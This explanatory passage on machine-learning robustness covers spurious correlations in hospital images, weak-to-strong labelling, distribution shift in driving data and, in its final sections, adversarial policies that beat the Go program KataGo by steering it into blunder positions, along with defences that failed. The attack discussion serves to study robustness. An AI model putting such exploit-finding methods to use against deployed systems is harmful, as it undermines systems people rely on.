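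Suppose that 10% of the patients in one hospital's images have pneumonia, and 50% in another's. If the two hospitals' machines leave slightly different marks on the images, a network can learn to use the marks as evidence of pneumonia. The marks change the odds of pneumonia by a factor of nine, though they show nothing about the patient's lungs. The network is then more likely to miss a faint case from the first hospital, and training it on thousands more images with the same imbalance would strengthen the mistake.

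One remedy is to balance the data so that the disease is equally common in each hospital's images. Compton and colleagues report that this only sometimes removes the correlation and improves accuracy. Testing on images from a hospital that supplied no training data would help developers find out whether the problem remains.

Balancing the inputs may also fail if the labels come from a model that has learned the misleading correlation. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) describes experiments on four data sets in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. When the weaker model was free of the correlation, a larger share of minority examples increased the strong model's gain. When the weaker model relied on the correlation, moving towards balance reduced the gain, so the labels have to be improved before minority examples are added.

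#### The world changes

Recordings made before a road layout existed contain no examples of it. Suppose a company records a million examples a year, and each kind of input disappears after two years and is replaced by a new one. Any current kind can then appear only in the latest two million examples. Keeping recordings for more than two years therefore doesn't reduce the error on individual kinds, but recording twice as many examples a year does.

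This is an extreme case, and general skills such as judging distances last much longer than facts about a particular junction. For information that changes quickly, an update outside the network may be better than retraining. Waymo says it continuously updates the detailed maps its cars use, and that the maps let the onboard computer concentrate on what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. The company gives no figures for how many failures the updates prevent.

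#### An opponent looks for weaknesses

All the error rates so far assume that inputs arrive with fixed probabilities, but an opponent can choose an input that would almost never occur by chance. If a system fails only on a kind of input that makes up one in a billion inputs, its average error is negligible until someone discovers that kind and uses it every time.

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against it. The opponents were not strong players, but they steered KataGo into unusual positions where it made serious blunders. Human experts could learn to do the same without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs.

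Adding the opponents' games to KataGo's training did not remove the underlying weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- training on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness,
- repeatedly training new attackers and retraining the program against them,
- and changing the design of the network.

Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old "cyclic" attack. The programs had therefore learned to counter particular attacks but not the cyclic type in general, even though Go has fixed rules and a simulator can produce any number of games.

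A developer could make attacks harder to find by limiting how often an opponent may test the system, but this only delays discovery, and one successful attacker can tell others. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defences need to generalise more efficiently from the attacks used in training, and that training needs a greater variety of attacks.
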